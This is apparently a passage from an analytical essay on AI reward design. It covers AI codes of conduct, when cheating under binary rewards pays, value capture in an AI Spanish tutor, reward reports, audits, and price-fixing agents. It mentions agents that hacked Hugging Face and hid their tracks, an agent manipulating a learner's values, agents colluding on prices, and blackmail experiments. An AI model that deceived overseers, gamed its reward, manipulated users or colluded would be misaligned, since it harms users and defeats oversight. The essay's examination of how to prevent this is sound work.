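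Some central control also protects decentralised cooperation. Laws against price-fixing, for example, keep companies competing by restricting what they may agree among themselves. Making cooperation "the natural thing to do", as Sutton wants, would probably require similar laws and someone to enforce them.

### Companies that write the values down

Some developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic has had a constitution for its Claude models for years. Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026. The 37-page draft will guide them from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

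BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) says Microsoft's code would require an AI never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways people can understand. Microsoft wrote the code over five or six months with advice from experts, then asked for public comments for six weeks. Microsoft left some questions open, including how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. An AI tutor would face that question whenever a learner failed an exam.

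Anthropic and Microsoft disagree about whether their AIs could have moral status. Anthropic's constitution says the company is "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could have feelings or moral status. Microsoft's code says that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare, rights or legal personhood. In contrast to Microsoft, Sutton argued in Toronto that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. If an AI's interests count morally, it is one of the parties affected by its reward function, but neither ratings nor exam results reflect those interests.

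Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that the matter had become urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and sometimes tried to cover their tracks. Suleyman wants the leading companies to coordinate so that people keep control of the technology. Sutton would presumably see this as another call for centralised control. But agents that hide what they are doing also undermine the decentralised cooperation he favours, because nobody can safely cooperate with them.

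Written rules are easier to criticise than a reward network. Anyone can read Microsoft's draft and object to a sentence, but the learner can't look up how her tutor interprets "learn Spanish". Anthropic's experiments on blackmail suggest that models learn more from reasons than from bare examples, and a document can include reasons. But Microsoft still decides which comments to accept and can rewrite the document later.

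Turning a rule into a reward is also harder than writing the rule. Microsoft's draft treats any breach of the code as a failure, which is meant to stop an AI from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task. If a developer applied this literally, with a reward of 1 for completing a task within the rules and 0 for anything else, an agent that expected to fail within the rules would have nothing to lose by cheating. It would get 0 if the grader noticed and 1 if not. A detected breach must therefore score lower than an honest failure. If the grader catches one breach in five, the penalty must be more than four times the reward for success, because at exactly four times, the expected reward from cheating is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as for an honest failure.

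Even a perfectly enforced code wouldn't determine what the agent should aim for. An AI Spanish tutor rewarded for exam scores could accept every correction, speak clearly and never lie, yet still avoid conversation because the exam gives conversation too little weight. Codes like Microsoft's limit how an agent pursues its reward, but someone else may choose the reward.

### When people adopt the metric as their own goal

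The learner's ratings can correct the tutor only while she still wants something other than a high mark. If she comes to want only the mark, she has undergone what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value capture*. A person starts with values that are rich and hard to put into words. An institution or a device provides a simple version of them, usually a number, and the person begins to make decisions based on that version instead. For example, someone buys a step tracker to become healthier and a year later cares mainly about the step count.

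Value capture differs from a Goodhart effect because the person comes to want what the metric measures, and so has no reason to complain when the metric drifts away from its purpose. With a Goodhart effect alone, someone who still cares about the purpose can notice the drift and complain.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the tutor's teaching gets the learner to 9 out of 10 on practice exams but leaves her conversation at 4. At first, conversation makes up 80% of her satisfaction and exam marks 20%, so she rates the tutor (0.8 × 4) + (0.2 × 9) = 5. After a year of weekly marks, the proportions have reversed, and she rates the same teaching (0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 9) = 8. The outer process treats the higher rating as evidence that the reward function is good, even though she still can't follow what her son's in-laws are saying.

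An agent could speed this up by mentioning her score in every lesson, praising her whenever it rose and describing her progress only in terms of the score. A yearly paper test can't do that. An agent that planned far enough ahead would also have a motive, because a learner who has come to love marks is easier to satisfy. Even without a motive, if learners who care about marks give higher ratings, ordinary training would favour whatever the agent did to make them care.

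On the other hand, the agent could protect her from the metric by not showing it to her. A step tracker works by showing people a number, but an agent could train on exam results and talk to her only about the phone calls she hopes to make. Nguyen also objects that captured values come ready-made from an institution and don't fit the individual's life. A reward function that adapted to each user would fit better than one exam for everybody, provided it adapted to her values before it changed them.

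People sometimes also want to be captured, at least for a while. A learner who would otherwise give up might be glad to become obsessed with a score for three months. The danger is greater if she never chose the obsession and can't easily go back.

A trial could measure the effect. Researchers would ask learners to write down why they want to learn Spanish, then randomly assign them to agents that do or don't display a score. After six months, the researchers would ask the same question again, show the learners their original answers and ask whether they endorse any change. A drop in references to friends, family or travel among those who saw the score would be evidence of capture. Researchers could not detect capture from ratings of the lessons, which might even go up.

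### Publishing the reward, checking it and asking other people

A *reward report* is a public document that records which signals a learning system optimises, why its designers chose them, whom they consulted and how the system has changed since release. The Spanish tutor's report could name the exam, give the share of marks for speaking and state how much a rating can change the reward. The exam board would then find out about its role, and the learner could see in advance that the tutor might neglect conversation.

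A report is harder to write when the reward function is a neural network that changes for each user. With a million learners and weekly updates, there could be 52 million versions in a year. The developer could instead publish the rules for updating the network and its results on a fixed set of requests, such as how the reward changes when a user writes "I want to talk to my in-laws" instead of "I need a certificate". Each learner could also get a short summary of their own reward function. However, a detailed report might help outsiders exploit the agent. For example, a supplier could learn which figures a purchasing agent checks.

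Publishing the metric also doesn't show whether it works, which takes an outside check like the one that exposed the bias in the hospital software. An auditor could phone 200 of the school's learners and 200 similar learners from ordinary classes, and count how many can hold a five-minute conversation in Spanish. At that size, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the audit would catch a serious failure but could miss a modest one.

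Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. Auditors would then have to rely more on behavioural tests, and repeat them because the agent keeps learning. They would also need the power to act on the results. For example, a school that advertises its exam pass rate may not want to hear that its learners can't hold a conversation, so an auditor who can only write to the school may achieve nothing.

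Mathewson suggests that future rewards might come from many people in a community, and that designers could ask them to describe success or to rank whole sequences of behaviour. Asking the people an agent affects is hard because, as he also notes, people often disagree with one another and sometimes with their own views from the day before.

The result can depend on how the votes of the people affected are counted. Suppose two shops each sell 100 drinks a week at $2.00. Each drink costs the shop $1.50, so each shop makes $50 a week. Their agents agree to charge $2.50, and each shop then sells 80 drinks and makes $80. The owners gain $60 between them, while customers pay $80 more for the 160 drinks they still buy, and 40 sales no longer happen. If each owner had one vote and the customers shared one, the price-fixing would pass by two votes to one. With one vote per person, the customers would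 stop it, but they could also vote for prices so low that both shops closed.

Competitors' complaints need care because fair competition also hurts them. A shop has a good claim against the agent if it loses sales to a lie, but not if it loses them to a lower price. Developers could let outsiders report specific wrongs, such as false statements and price-fixing, and reduce the agent's reward only after an independent investigator had confirmed the report. This would be slower and more expensive than collecting the owner's ratings, and an investigator paid by the owner would have a reason to find in the owner's favour.
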